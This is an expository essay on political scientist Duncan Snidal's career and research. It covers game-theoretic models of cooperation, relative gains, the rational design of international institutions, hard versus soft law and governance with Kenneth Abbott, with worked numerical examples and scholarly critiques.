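# Duncan Snidal: his career and his work on international institutions, from game theory to advanced AI

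## Who is Duncan Snidal, and what problem did he start from?

Duncan Snidal is a political scientist at Oxford, where he is a professor of international relations and a fellow of Nuffield College. He studies when states cooperate, when they fail to, and what kinds of international institutions they set up to help them cooperate. An international institution is a set of rules that states, and sometimes other actors, agree on to govern their conduct on some matter, with or without a formal body to run it. Examples include the conventions on radio and air traffic.

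Snidal taught for many years at the University of Chicago, where he applied game theory to world politics in his early papers. He later developed rational design with Barbara Koremenos and Charles Lipson, the claim that states shape institutions on purpose to solve particular problems. He also wrote with Kenneth Abbott on international law and indirect governance. He co-wrote two papers on institutions for advanced AI, in 2023 and 2025.

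### Career

Snidal took his doctorate at Yale. His article *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) cites his 1981 dissertation, *Interdependence, regimes and international cooperation*, and a 1979 article on public goods and property rights. His university profiles list no earlier degree.

By the autumn of 1985 he was an assistant professor of political science at Chicago, according to the contributors' notes in *World Politics* (1985) and *International Organization* (1985). He and Lipson co-directed the university's Program on Interdependent Political Economy. He was also finishing a book on the game theory of cooperation, but the book is not among the publications listed on Nuffield College's profile *Duncan Snidal*. An undated biography from the Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs, lists him as an associate professor in both the political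 science department and the Harris School, Chicago's school of public policy. At that time he also directed the Program on International Politics, Economics, and Security and chaired the Committee on International Relations.

The year he moved to Oxford is uncertain, since neither his Nuffield profile nor the Munich profile described below gives it. He took part in an Oxford conference on constructivist research on 30 April 2013, which appears in Oxford Podcasts' *Politics and International Relations Podcasts*, but he may not have had a post there yet. He had one by 14 July 2016, when the British Academy, the United Kingdom's national body for the humanities and social sciences, elected him a Fellow. Oxford announced the election in *Duncan Snidal elected as a Fellow of the British Academy* (2016). The British Academy lists his fields as international relations theory, with an emphasis on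 cooperation and the design of institutions, along with international law, political economy and transnational regulation. He is also professor emeritus at Chicago.

He co-founded and co-edits the journal *International Theory*. He is also a general editor of a planned twelve-volume set of Oxford Handbooks of International Relations, according to *Prof. Duncan Snidal, Ph.D*, his profile at the Center for Advanced Studies of Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University. He was a visiting fellow there in May and June 2019, in Bernhard Zangl's research group on power shifts and institutional change, and again from April to June 2024. Nuffield now lists him as a Senior Research Fellow. His current projects there concern informal bodies such as the G20 and the governance of cross-border production.

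### Two kinds of cooperation problem

States have no government above them. If one breaks a treaty, no police force or court can reliably make it comply. International relations scholars call this lack of a higher authority anarchy, and in the 1980s they disagreed about how much cooperation it allows. *Less filling, tastes great* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1994) summarises the dispute. Realists thought that states facing threats to their survival must watch their position relative to others, which leaves less room for cooperation and for institutions. Neoliberals pointed to the many cases in which states do cooperate, and to a result from game theory that players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation.

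That result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. The payoffs in the table below come from *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a teaching post by a political scientist, with five points added to each so that mutual defection counts as zero. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

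| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | −5, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the two states have agreed to limit their missiles. If B keeps to the limit, A gets 4 by complying and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets -5 by complying and 0 by cheating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cheat and get 0, when they could have had 4 by complying. The agreement doesn't prevent this, because each state still gains by breaking it.

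Repetition can change this. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a state puts today on one point of payoff in the next round. Suppose each side will answer a first defection by defecting for good. Cooperation is then worth 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ), while cheating brings 5 once and nothing afterwards, so cooperation is at least as good as cheating when δ is at least 0.2. This weight on later rounds is called the shadow of the future. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of reconnaissance satellites, where each side leaves the other's alone because it expects retaliation in kind. Institutions can help by making meetings regular and cheating easier to spot.

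The argument assumes that the same game is played repeatedly. The 2024 post objects that when one side's first defection could destroy the other, there is no second round in which to retaliate.

Snidal accepted the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model but thought his colleagues were mistaken to treat it as the only problem of cooperation. In his 1985 article, he compared it with a coordination game, in which all sides want to make the same choice but may disagree about which one.

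| Coordination game | B adopts standard 1 | B adopts standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts standard 1** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts standard 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Once both states use standard 1, neither wants to leave it. B would have preferred standard 2, but its payoff would drop from 2 to 0 if it switched alone. Such an agreement needs no inspectors or penalties. Reaching the agreement is harder, because A wants standard 1 and B wants standard 2, and each has a reason to hold out in the hope that the other gives way.

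The institutions should differ accordingly. An agreement to limit missiles needs some way to detect and punish cheating. A radio standard may need only a place to negotiate and a published rule. That rule will be stable and hard to replace, because even a state that dislikes it gains nothing by being the first to abandon it. Snidal compared the two games while varying the number of strategies, rounds and players, and the distribution of power among the players. He found that the games had different implications for how formal, stable and adaptable an institution would be. He meant the coordination game to complement the Prisoner's Dilemma, not replace it.

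Arthur Stein had made a similar distinction in 1982. According to Fearon, Stein classified the International Coffee Agreement and the US-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as Prisoner's Dilemmas, and product standards and conventions on radio and air traffic as coordination problems.

An analyst who uses game theory has to know which game a given pair of states is playing. "The Game Theory of International Politics", a companion essay Snidal published in *World Politics* in 1985, distinguished game theory proper from the use of games as metaphors or analogies, but the difficulty remained. By 1991 he was calling the choice among games "a tough problem at the foundations of IR theory". Fearon thought this choice was so hard because two-by-two games are poor models of what leaders face. There are always many ways to write an arms or trade treaty, so states must first bargain over which version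 to adopt and only then enforce it. On this view, almost every negotiation contains both of Snidal's problems, one after the other.

Fearon also found that the two stages interact. A long shadow of the future makes a deal easier to enforce, but it also gives each party more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with them for longer. Fearon thought this explained the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory did. Snidal had made part of this point in 1985, writing that repetition could make states care more about who gets what in a coordination game, though he expected the stability of the arrangement to outweigh this.

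Fearon's criticism seems right, but it only counts against classifying whole issues, with arms control as one kind of problem and standards as another. The distinction between disagreeing over terms and being tempted to cheat still holds, and Fearon's own model has a stage for each.

### Cooperation after a dominant power declines

Another explanation of cooperation under anarchy was that one very powerful state supplies it. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, called this the most prominent approach among American political scientists to explaining economic relations between the advanced capitalist countries since 1945. According to the theory, the world economy is most likely to be open and stable when one state, the hegemon, dominates. This implied that if American power was waning, an open and stable world economy would become less likely.

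In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985), Snidal separated two versions of the theory. In the benevolent version, the hegemon provides something that benefits everyone, and in the coercive version, it makes other states contribute. Both versions assume that the hegemon's provision is a public good, which states can enjoy without contributing to it, and that states cannot act collectively to provide it. Snidal thought the first assumption narrowed the theory's range and the second was probably false. He used formal models to show that if a few sizeable states can organise themselves, they can keep cooperation going after the hegemon declines, and may even produce greater total benefits that are shared more fairly.

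An invented example shows how that could happen. A monetary system comes in a basic version that costs 10 and a fuller version that costs 14. A hegemon values them at 12 and 15, and two small states each value them at 3 and 4.5. If the hegemon pays alone, it chooses the basic version, which nets it 2 rather than 1, and the three states together gain 8. If power then evens out so that each state values the basic version at 6 and the fuller one at 8, none would pay for either alone. But if they split the cost of the fuller version, their joint benefit is 24 and their joint gain is 10, shared equally. Whether they can do so depends on whether each can make its payment conditional on the others', which is easier among three states than among thirty.

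Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that a hegemon's decline need not end cooperation, but they called his defence of the point ill-founded and built a different model to support it. The conclusion is still only about what is possible, and neither model establishes how often a group of middling powers will organise itself.

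### Relative gains

Joseph Grieco, a realist at Duke University, argued in 1988 that neoliberals were too optimistic because they assumed each state cares only about its own payoff. A partner may later become an enemy, so a state may refuse a deal that benefits it if the other side benefits more. What a state gains compared with others is called its relative gain, as opposed to its absolute gain.

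Snidal turned the worry into a formula in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). A Japanese article on bargaining, by Ebina (海老名, 2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス*, restates the two-state version as follows:

U = A − rB

Here A is the state's own absolute gain and B is the other state's. The number r is greater than zero and measures how much the other's gain troubles the state, whether from fear or envy. When r = 1, only the difference between the two gains matters to the state, and one side's advantage is exactly the other's loss.

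If r = 0.5, a deal that gives a state 1 and its rival 4 is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the state turns it down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the value of mutual cooperation falls from 4 to 4 − 2 = 2. The value of cheating on a cooperative partner rises from 5 to 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, because the partner's loss of 5 now counts as a benefit. Repetition can then sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.73, up from 0.2. Snidal granted that the realists have a point when there are only two states.

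Snidal did not accept that relative gains turn every situation into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two states each get 4 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does, while a state that defects alone gets 1 and leaves its partner with −1. If neither state cares about relative gains, cooperation is the best response to cooperation. It still is when r, the weight on relative gains, is 0.5, by 2 to 1.5. Defection becomes the better choice whatever the partner does only when r passes 0.6. At r = 0.8, defecting against a cooperative partner brings 1.8, while cooperating brings 0.8. Ebina reports the general result that, among the standard games, those that do not start as a Prisoner's Dilemma become one only when r is high.

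More states weaken the effect further. The arithmetic that follows is an illustration and not Snidal's own model. Suppose each state compares its gain with the *average* gain of all the others, and that two of them make a deal which leaves the rest where they were. With n states, the partner's gain enters the average divided by n − 1, so its weight falls from r to r/(n − 1). Both partners also pull ahead of everyone outside the deal. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with r = 0.5:

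| States | Weight on the partner's gain | Mutual cooperation | Cheating a cooperator | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 6.25 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 3.8 | 5.25 | 0.28 |

A state that refused the lopsided deal when it had one rival would accept it among six, where the deal is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. In the other game, with r = 0.8, adding a third state is enough to make cooperation the best response to cooperation again.

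This argument depends heavily on the averaging. If a state compares itself with only one rival, the weight stays at r however many countries there are. Snidal left room for something like this when he allowed that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation where a few states are the most central actors.

Even between two states, a strong concern for relative gains may slow cooperation without stopping it. Ebina simulated two governments that renegotiate an agreement round after round, starting from the point (3, 3), with the efficient outcome at (0.5, 0.5). With no concern for relative gains, they had almost reached that outcome by the seventh round. With a weight of 1 on relative gains, they never moved. With a weight of 0.9, they had reached only (1.07, 1.07) after ten rounds and needed about a hundred to reach the efficient outcome. Governments in that position may give up before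 then, because each further round brings them little gain by their own measure.

In a published exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal defended the model and added a proof meant to show that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disliked. That answers the charge that the result was a product of those assumptions, but a proof cannot determine whether actual governments facing a dangerous rival spread their attention across many other states.

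Grieco also criticised Robert Powell, of the University of California, Berkeley, who was not himself a critic of Snidal. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other reasons why states might be sensitive to relative gains. In reply, Powell discussed the benefits of different assumptions about states' preferences and constraints. His work still raises a difficulty for Snidal's formula. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* recounts Powell's 1994 argument that the debate had mistaken an effect for a cause. He argued that how much a state minds another's gains depends on its security, for instance on whether attack is easier than defence. On that view, r itself needs explaining and will vary between pairs of states and between issues.

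The same post makes a stronger claim, drawn partly from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, that all gains are relative because anything worth fighting over can be divided, and a larger share for one side is a smaller share for the other. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed. The claim holds for territory but fits the missile agreement in the first table less well, because the two states there get a total of eight points if they cooperate and none if they do not. They may still quarrel over how to divide the eight points, which is the bargaining problem Fearon described.

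## Why do international institutions differ so much in their rules?

Snidal's early papers were mostly about whether states cooperate at all. When states do cooperate, the rules they write vary a great deal. The United Nations admits almost any state, while the G7 admits only rich ones. Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, but larger economies have more votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Some trade agreements let a government suspend its obligations in an emergency, whereas the obligations in the Outer Space Treaty are rigid.

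Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that the rules differ because states deliberately design institutions to solve the particular problems they face. Barbara Koremenos had taken her doctorate at Chicago and was teaching at the University of California, Los Angeles. The project began in a workshop at Chicago and filled the autumn 2001 issue of *International Organization* with a framework article, eight studies by other scholars, an invited critique and a conclusion. It became a book of the same title in 2004.

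Realists objected that institutions merely reflect the power of their members. Koremenos and her co-authors replied that states fight over an institution's design because it affects outcomes and is hard to change. Germany and Japan, for example, have never been able to reverse the 1944–45 decision that left them without permanent seats on the Security Council.

### Five features and four kinds of problem

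The framework covers explicit, negotiated arrangements, from the World Health Organization to diplomatic immunity, but not tacit understandings. It compares the arrangements on five features.

| Feature | What varies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who may join | The UN is open to nearly all states, the G7 only to rich ones |
| Scope | Which issues the rules cover | A 1965 US–Canada agreement dealt only with cars; the World Trade Organization (WTO) deals with most trade |
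| Centralization | Whether one body gathers information, hosts bargaining or enforces rules | The IMF publishes its members' payments statistics; most bilateral treaties have no organization |
| Control | How members make decisions, especially by votes and vetoes | Equal votes in the General Assembly, weighted votes in the IMF |
| Flexibility | How the rules adjust to new circumstances | Escape clauses in trade agreements; commodity agreements that expire after five to seven years |

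Two of the problems meant to explain these features are the ones Snidal compared in 1985. A distribution problem is a disagreement over terms, as when Canada and the United States divide a known catch of salmon. An enforcement problem is the temptation to cheat, and its severity is measured by the lowest δ, or weight on the next round, that can sustain cooperation. In the missile agreement, raising the payoff from cheating from 5 to 8 would increase the minimum δ from 0.2 to 0.5. Both problems are matters of degree in the framework, so an analyst no longer has to choose a single game.

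The other problems are the number of actors, including how unequal they are, and uncertainty. States may be unsure what others are doing, what others want, or how the world works, such as how much oil lies under disputed islands.

### The reasoning behind the conjectures

Koremenos and colleagues used these problems to develop sixteen conjectures about institutional design. They called them conjectures because they had adapted them loosely from existing formal models rather than deriving them from a single model.

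One conjecture is that flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world. Suppose a trade agreement is worth 4 to a government in a normal year and −10 in a year when imports ruin a major industry, and that the chance of such a year is 0.3. (The figures here and below are invented.) The agreement is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2 on average, so the government won't sign. If an escape clause lets it suspend the agreement in a bad year for a penalty of 1, the average rises to 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5, and it signs. Without the penalty, the government would suspend the agreement whenever compliance was inconvenient. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner developed this last point formally in their study for the project.

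Another conjecture is that membership becomes more restrictive when states are unsure of one another's preferences. A state that shares an alliance's aims might gain 5 by joining, and one that wants the protection without the obligations might gain 2. If meeting the entry conditions reduces each state's gain by 3, only the first will apply, and the members can infer that it shares their aims. If meeting them reduces the gain by only 1, both will apply and the members learn nothing. Andrew Kydd used this logic to explain why NATO required new members to have secure democracies, civilian control of the military and no border disputes. His model also implied that strict criteria would make enlargement less alarming to Russia, since an alliance with aggressive plans would have admitted more states.

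Centralization should increase with the number of actors and with uncertainty about their behaviour. Seven states that watch each other in pairs have 21 relationships to track, and forty states have 780. When information is poor, a state may mistake an accident for cheating and retaliate, and its target may take the retaliation for a fresh violation. A central body, even one with no power to punish, can collect reports once and share them with everyone. The International Coffee Organization did this with importers' reports of what exporters had shipped.

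### Salt in the Rhine

Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach's study of environmental agreements illustrates several conjectures with one case. France and other upstream states discharged chlorides into the Rhine, which harmed the Netherlands downstream. If cutting the discharge cost France 10 and benefited the Netherlands by 15, the two together would gain 5, but France would lose by signing a treaty that dealt only with pollution.

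The conjectures on scope suggest adding something else to the deal. If the Netherlands pays France 12, France gains 2 and the Netherlands gains 3. The payment also helps enforce the deal, because the Netherlands can withhold it if the pollution continues. The Netherlands did compensate France. Mitchell and Keilbach argued that a weak victim has to offer rewards, whereas a strong one can threaten sanctions, which cost it less than rewards would.

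The case counts against two other conjectures. Under the framework, severe enforcement problems should lead to restricted membership, since a small club can exclude cheats. But a treaty without the polluter would have been useless to the Dutch. The framework also did not account for the value of rigid rules. In this kind of exchange, each side's benefit depends on the other doing exactly what it promised, so both have reason to avoid loose terms.

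### Results and the quality of the tests

In the concluding article, *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) collected the eight studies' 37 verdicts on the conjectures. Of these, 25 supported a conjecture outright, four contradicted one outright, and eight were qualified. All five studies that considered whether uncertainty about the world leads to flexibility found that it did. The conjectures about enforcement did worst, with half of their eight tests going against them. All three studies that examined the link between enforcement and restricted membership rejected it, and the editors noted that institutions rarely expel anyone. This partly supported Snidal's 1985 complaint that his colleagues paid too much attention to cheating, though in these studies uncertainty mattered even more than distribution.

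The verdicts are weaker evidence than the totals suggest. Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, pointed out that nine of the sixteen conjectures came up in two studies or fewer, and one in none. Two of the eight studies were mainly formal models, and one of these, Kydd's, assumed the uncertainty that was supposed to explain NATO's criteria. The studies also measured the same feature in different ways, and often recorded only that a problem existed, not how severe it was. James Morrow's study of treaties on prisoners of war counted in favour of restrictive membership, although any state willing to ratify the treaties could join.

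John Duffield, a political scientist at Georgia State University, also found gaps in the framework itself:

- Its definition leaves out unwritten institutions and those that states impose on others. It also neglects the way institutions create new actors, as the UN Charter created the Security Council.
- Centralization is too broad a category. A task may fall to the whole membership, to a few members or to an independent body such as the European Commission, and these are very different arrangements.
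- The framework has no separate place for power, ideas or institutions that already exist.
- It does not predict which remedy states will choose when several would work. A distribution problem, for instance, might lead to wider membership, wider scope or more flexibility.

In *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time*, Koremenos and Snidal (2003) replied that they had deliberately limited the project to explicit, observable arrangements, and that a shared theory made the case studies more informative together than separately. This is a fair defence of the narrow definition, but it doesn't resolve the problem of inconsistent measurement, because findings on the same conjecture can be combined only if the authors mean the same thing by its terms.

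The editors had already argued in 2001 that leaving out power would bias the results only if it was correlated with the problems they did include, and they saw no reason to think it was. Duffield disagreed, because power affects how much a state loses when its partner cheats, and so how severe the enforcement problem is. The Rhine case seems to favour him, since relative power helped determine who paid. The editors also applied Mitchell and Keilbach's argument to North Korea's nuclear programme. It predicted that the United States, as the stronger state, would use coercion, but the United States offered light-water reactors instead. Koremenos and colleagues explained this by North Korea's economic isolation, which left little for sanctions to hurt. The explanation is plausible, but they reached it after they knew the outcome.

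### Norms, foresight and a random sample of treaties

Alexander Wendt, a leading constructivist, wrote the invited critique. Constructivists hold that shared ideas and norms shape what states want. In *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001), Wendt questioned whether anyone can learn to design good institutions by explaining past designs. Designers work towards an uncertain future, so they also need to know which institutions are effective and which values to pursue. He also suggested that states sometimes choose a rule because it is appropriate rather than for its expected consequences. He thought this would make them prefer rigid rules on human rights, and observed that no treaty makes an exception for mass murder.

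Koremenos had coded the provisions of 149 randomly chosen international agreements and found escape clauses in 24 per cent of the human rights agreements but only 5.4 per cent of the economic ones. Human rights agreements were also relatively flexible in their provisions for renegotiation, withdrawal and amendment. The comparison undercuts Wendt's general claim, though the percentages rest on small groups of treaties. Norms could still play a role. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency but never the ban on torture, so a treaty can be flexible in general and still be rigid where the norm is strongest.

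Random sampling also answers one of Duffield's complaints, because the researcher no longer picks the cases. Koremenos later extended the work to 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security, and published the results in *The Continent of International Law* (2016). About half of the agreements had provisions for settling disputes. Such provisions were more common where the underlying problem involved uncertainty or an incentive to cheat, much as the framework predicts. But the coder still has to judge how severe each problem was, which is harder than recording whether a treaty contains a clause.

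The editors conceded more to Wendt on foresight. They had treated uncertainty as risk, where designers know the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities, and they accepted that this leaves out outcomes nobody has thought of. They replied that flexible rules and a capable central body should also help with such surprises. They agreed, too, that scholars needed to study whether institutions work, which the project had set aside. In the framework article, they had already acknowledged that states misjudge their circumstances and that many designs fail. Badly designed institutions are therefore compatible with the theory of rational design, but they make it harder to test, because an institution's features may reflect either the problem it was meant to solve or its designers' mistakes.

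### Use, select, change, create

Snidal returned to the subject in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), written with Joseph Jupille and Walter Mattli. For the 2001 project, Mattli had studied how firms choose among existing arbitration tribunals. Duffield thought that study fitted the framework poorly because the firms were not designing anything. The 2013 book made choosing among existing institutions part of the theory.

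Jupille, Mattli and Snidal argued that states facing a new problem first try to use the institution that already deals with such matters. If the result is unsatisfactory, they select another existing institution. If none is suitable, they try to change the rules of one, and they create a new institution only if that fails. Each step tends to require more resources and have less predictable results than the one before. The book's cases run from the Mixed Courts of Egypt, which began hearing commercial disputes involving foreigners in the 1870s, to the WTO.

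The order depends on bounded rationality, the assumption that people have limited information and limited capacity to process it. They settle for the first option that is good enough rather than comparing every possible design. Suppose that, after costs, using the existing institution is worth 5 to a group of states, selecting another is worth 6, changing one is worth 7 and creating a new one is worth 8. Fully informed states would create a new one. States content with anything above 4 will keep using the existing one. If its value falls to 3, they will move to the alternative worth 6 without considering the remaining two options.

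The earlier framework had not assumed bounded rationality. Koremenos and colleagues accepted that institutions are costly to set up, but said in a note that such costs need not imply it. They also recognised that states sometimes move an issue between institutions. For instance, the countries that produce most patents moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the WTO because the WTO offered better enforcement. In 2001, Koremenos and colleagues treated this as another example of rational design. On the 2013 account, the countries would have looked for an alternative only because the existing body had become unsatisfactory, and they need not have found the best one.

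In the later theory, states still act on purpose, but institutions' rules fit their problems less closely. An institution's features may suit the problem its founders faced decades ago, and persist because nobody is dissatisfied enough to replace them. This explains old institutions better than the 2001 conjectures do. But analysts now also need an independent measure of how much dissatisfaction states will tolerate before they act. Without one, the theory could explain any delay after the fact.

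## What did he and Kenneth Abbott add about law, organizations and indirect rule?

By 1998, three years before the rational design articles appeared, Snidal was also writing with Kenneth Abbott, a scholar of international law. Their collaboration lasted more than twenty years. Most of their joint work concerns how much governance states should delegate to others and on what terms, a choice that the rational design framework treated only briefly.

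Abbott studied government at Cornell and law at Harvard. He taught at Northwestern University's law school from 1978 and moved to Arizona State in 2005, according to a curriculum vitae from Arizona State University (2021). In 1989 he published an article urging international lawyers to master regime theory, the political scientists' account of how shared rules sustain cooperation. Slaughter, Tulumello and Wood recall in *International Law and International Relations Theory* that he also called for a "joint discipline". Neither man's university profile covers how Abbott and Snidal began working together, but Northwestern's law school is in Chicago, and they tried out their 2000 article on hard and soft law at both men's universities.

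### Why states use organizations

An international organization is an institution with its own staff, budget and procedures, such as the World Bank. States can often manage without one by negotiating directly and signing a treaty. In *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) argued that states often use such organizations anyway because the organizations offer centralization and independence.

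Centralization, later one of the five features in the rational design framework, saves governments from arranging new talks whenever a problem comes up. It also lets them pool their resources. The World Bank, for example, borrows on the combined backing of its members and so gets better terms than most of them could get alone.

Independence means that the organization can act on its own within set limits. This matters because people judge an act partly by who performs it. A government may accept conditions on its budget from the IMF that it would find humiliating from the United States or a former colonial ruler. Abbott and Snidal called it laundering when an organization makes acceptable something that would be unacceptable if one state did it directly to another.

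Independence also makes information more useful. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a state is secretly breaking an arms agreement. Its rival would accuse it whether or not it was cheating, so the rival's accusation leaves the estimate at 30 per cent. An independent inspector reports a violation in 90 per cent of cases where there is one and in 10 per cent of cases where there is none. If the inspector reports a violation, the chance that the state is cheating rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 per cent.

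Powerful states can take this independence away, and they do limit it, for instance by holding most of the votes. But if they control an organization too openly, other states stop treating it as neutral, and it becomes much less useful to the powerful states too. Even a dominant state therefore has a reason to leave the staff some freedom.

The constructivists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore doubted that states stay in control. They argued in 1999 that international bureaucracies have their own authority and develop routines and beliefs that can lead to results no state wanted. Abbott and Snidal had acknowledged in 1998 that organizations help create norms and understandings, but they wrote mainly about how the autonomy of organizations benefits states. Two decades later, Snidal returned to the disadvantages it can have for them.

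### Hard and soft law

In 2000, *International Organization* published a special issue on legalization, meaning how far an agreement binds its parties, how precise it is, and how far it delegates interpretation and enforcement to third parties. Abbott and Snidal wrote this definition with Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik and Anne-Marie Slaughter, and used it in their own article to explain why states choose hard or soft law.

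They described agreements by their levels of obligation, precision and delegation, written as O, P and D. A capital letter means a high level, a small letter a moderate one and a dash a low one. For delegation, a body where governments only consult each other gets a dash, one that monitors members or offers non-binding arbitration gets a *d*, and a strong court gets a *D*. Hard law is high on all three, while soft law is weaker on at least one.

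Hard law is attractive mainly because it makes promises more credible. A state that breaks a legal commitment has more to lose, because doing so can damage its reputation across all its agreements. Abbott and Snidal noted that the United States, which often violated its treaties with Indian tribes in the nineteenth century, took care to distinguish them from its treaties with European countries. This suggests that other countries might otherwise have doubted its commitment to those treaties too.

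They also qualified Snidal's 1985 view that agreements on common standards largely enforce themselves. Such agreements may not enforce themselves when some parties would gain a great deal from moving everyone to a different standard and are able to try. Binding law can then reassure the others.

The drawbacks of hard law are the effort of negotiating it and the loss of autonomy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose cooperation is worth 10 to a government if its partner complies. A hard agreement secures compliance with a probability of 0.9 and takes effort worth 2 to negotiate, which leaves an expected value of 7 before any loss of autonomy. A soft agreement secures compliance with a probability of 0.6 and takes effort worth 0.5, which leaves 5.5. The government will choose the hard agreement if it values its lost autonomy at 1, but the soft one if it values that autonomy at 3.

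Uncertainty is another reason states choose soft law, because they can try a loose arrangement and learn from it before they commit. They may still misjudge what they are signing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet bloc and the West made non-binding pledges on security and human rights, mattered far more than American negotiators had expected.

Power complicates the choice. From the mid-1950s the Soviet Union gave its Eastern European allies subsidised fuel through the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance in return for their acquiescence. Abbott and Snidal coded that arrangement as {o,p,–}, meaning that it was moderately binding and moderately precise, with little delegation. It took fewer resources than constant coercion, but Moscow could still return to coercion, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968.

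### Is this too narrow a view of law?

Some of the doubts came from inside the special issue. In *Legalization, Trade Liberalization, and Domestic Politics*, Goldstein and Martin (2000) argued that more precise trade rules could reduce cooperation, because threatened industries can see exactly what they stand to lose and so have more reason to organise against a deal.

Finnemore and Stephen Toope, an international lawyer, took the criticism further in *Alternatives to "Legalization"* (2001), which called the definition "unnecessarily narrow". The definition left out customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding. It also made precision and delegation central, although some effective law has little of either. States often settle maritime boundaries by appeal to "equity", a vague standard that the International Court of Justice applied to the North Sea in 1969 and that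 has shaped continental shelf negotiations ever since. Outside Europe, human rights law works without compulsory courts.

Abbott and Snidal treated soft law as an existing tool that states use for strategic reasons. Finnemore and Toope made the more fundamental objection that soft law is still forming, and that how states treat it helps determine what it becomes. They argued that advocates promoted the precautionary principle in environmental law and practice gradually gave it substance, rather than anyone simply selecting it. They also thought the special issue had no theory of why states feel bound at all, and proposed legitimacy as the cause. In their view, people feel bound by rules that they helped to make and that are clear, consistent and possible to follow.

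They also drew on a study in the special issue by Ellen Lutz and Kathryn Sikkink of human rights in Latin America. It found that compliance was lowest on torture, where the law was most legalized, and highest on democratic government, where it was least legalized. This counts against the view that hard law produces compliance, though the framing article had not made that claim. States may also write their hardest law where they are most tempted to break it, in which case poor compliance would not show that the law had no effect.

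*Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001), the reply on behalf of the special issue, was short and rather sharp. It said the critics had offered no alternative concept that was both broader and coherent, and invited them to test their own claims. Abbott and Snidal's article already contained a better answer on custom. They had suggested that much customary law now results from deliberate political action, so their analysis would cover that part. They had also compared interest-based and normative explanations to a hammer and a wrench, which one person can use on the same job.

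That seems enough to defend legalization as a way of describing agreements, but it does not explain where a sense of obligation comes from. Finnemore and Toope have the stronger case on that question. Abbott and Snidal later widened their agenda. In *Law, Legalization and Politics* (2012), they proposed research on new forms of cooperation in the "penumbra" of international law.

Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, argued that hard and soft law can conflict, rather than serve as alternatives or as stages on the way to a stronger agreement. When powerful states disagree over who should gain, each may promote rules that undercut the other's. The United States and the European Union did this over genetically modified food, favouring different international bodies.

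### Rules made without states

Many rules that cross borders are not made by states. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott 2000), whose published version Snidal co-wrote, is about how private and state interests combine to produce different arrangements for setting standards. In 2009 Abbott and Snidal mapped such arrangements on a figure they called the governance triangle.

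The corners of the triangle stand for states, firms and civil-society groups. A scheme's position shows who takes part in running it. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which governments wrote, belong near the state corner. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own safety programme, belongs near the firms' corner. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, lies between firms and civil-society groups. From the 1980s onwards, more and more schemes appeared away from the state corner.

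Abbott and Snidal explained the mixed schemes by what each participant lacks. Regulating an industry takes expertise, independence, representation of the people affected and the capacity to carry out the rules. Firms know how their factories work, but outsiders will not trust them to inspect themselves. Campaigners have more independence but cannot change a production line. A scheme that includes both can cover more of the task, from putting an issue on the agenda to monitoring and enforcement.

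Such schemes do not always appear where they would be useful. A large firm that can write its own weak code has little reason to share control with its critics, unless it fears a boycott or government regulation. The state therefore influences even schemes it has no part in, and Abbott and Snidal described this influence as its "shadow". A scheme's place on the triangle also does not show how well it works, since two schemes with the same participants may differ greatly in how strictly they inspect.

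### Orchestration

If private bodies can regulate, an international organization with little power of its own might work through them. Abbott and Snidal (2021) collected their work on this idea, under the name "indirect governance", in *The Spectrum of International Institutions*. They had developed much of it with the German political scientists Bernhard Zangl, of Munich, and Philipp Genschel in a 2015 book on international organizations and a 2016 article.

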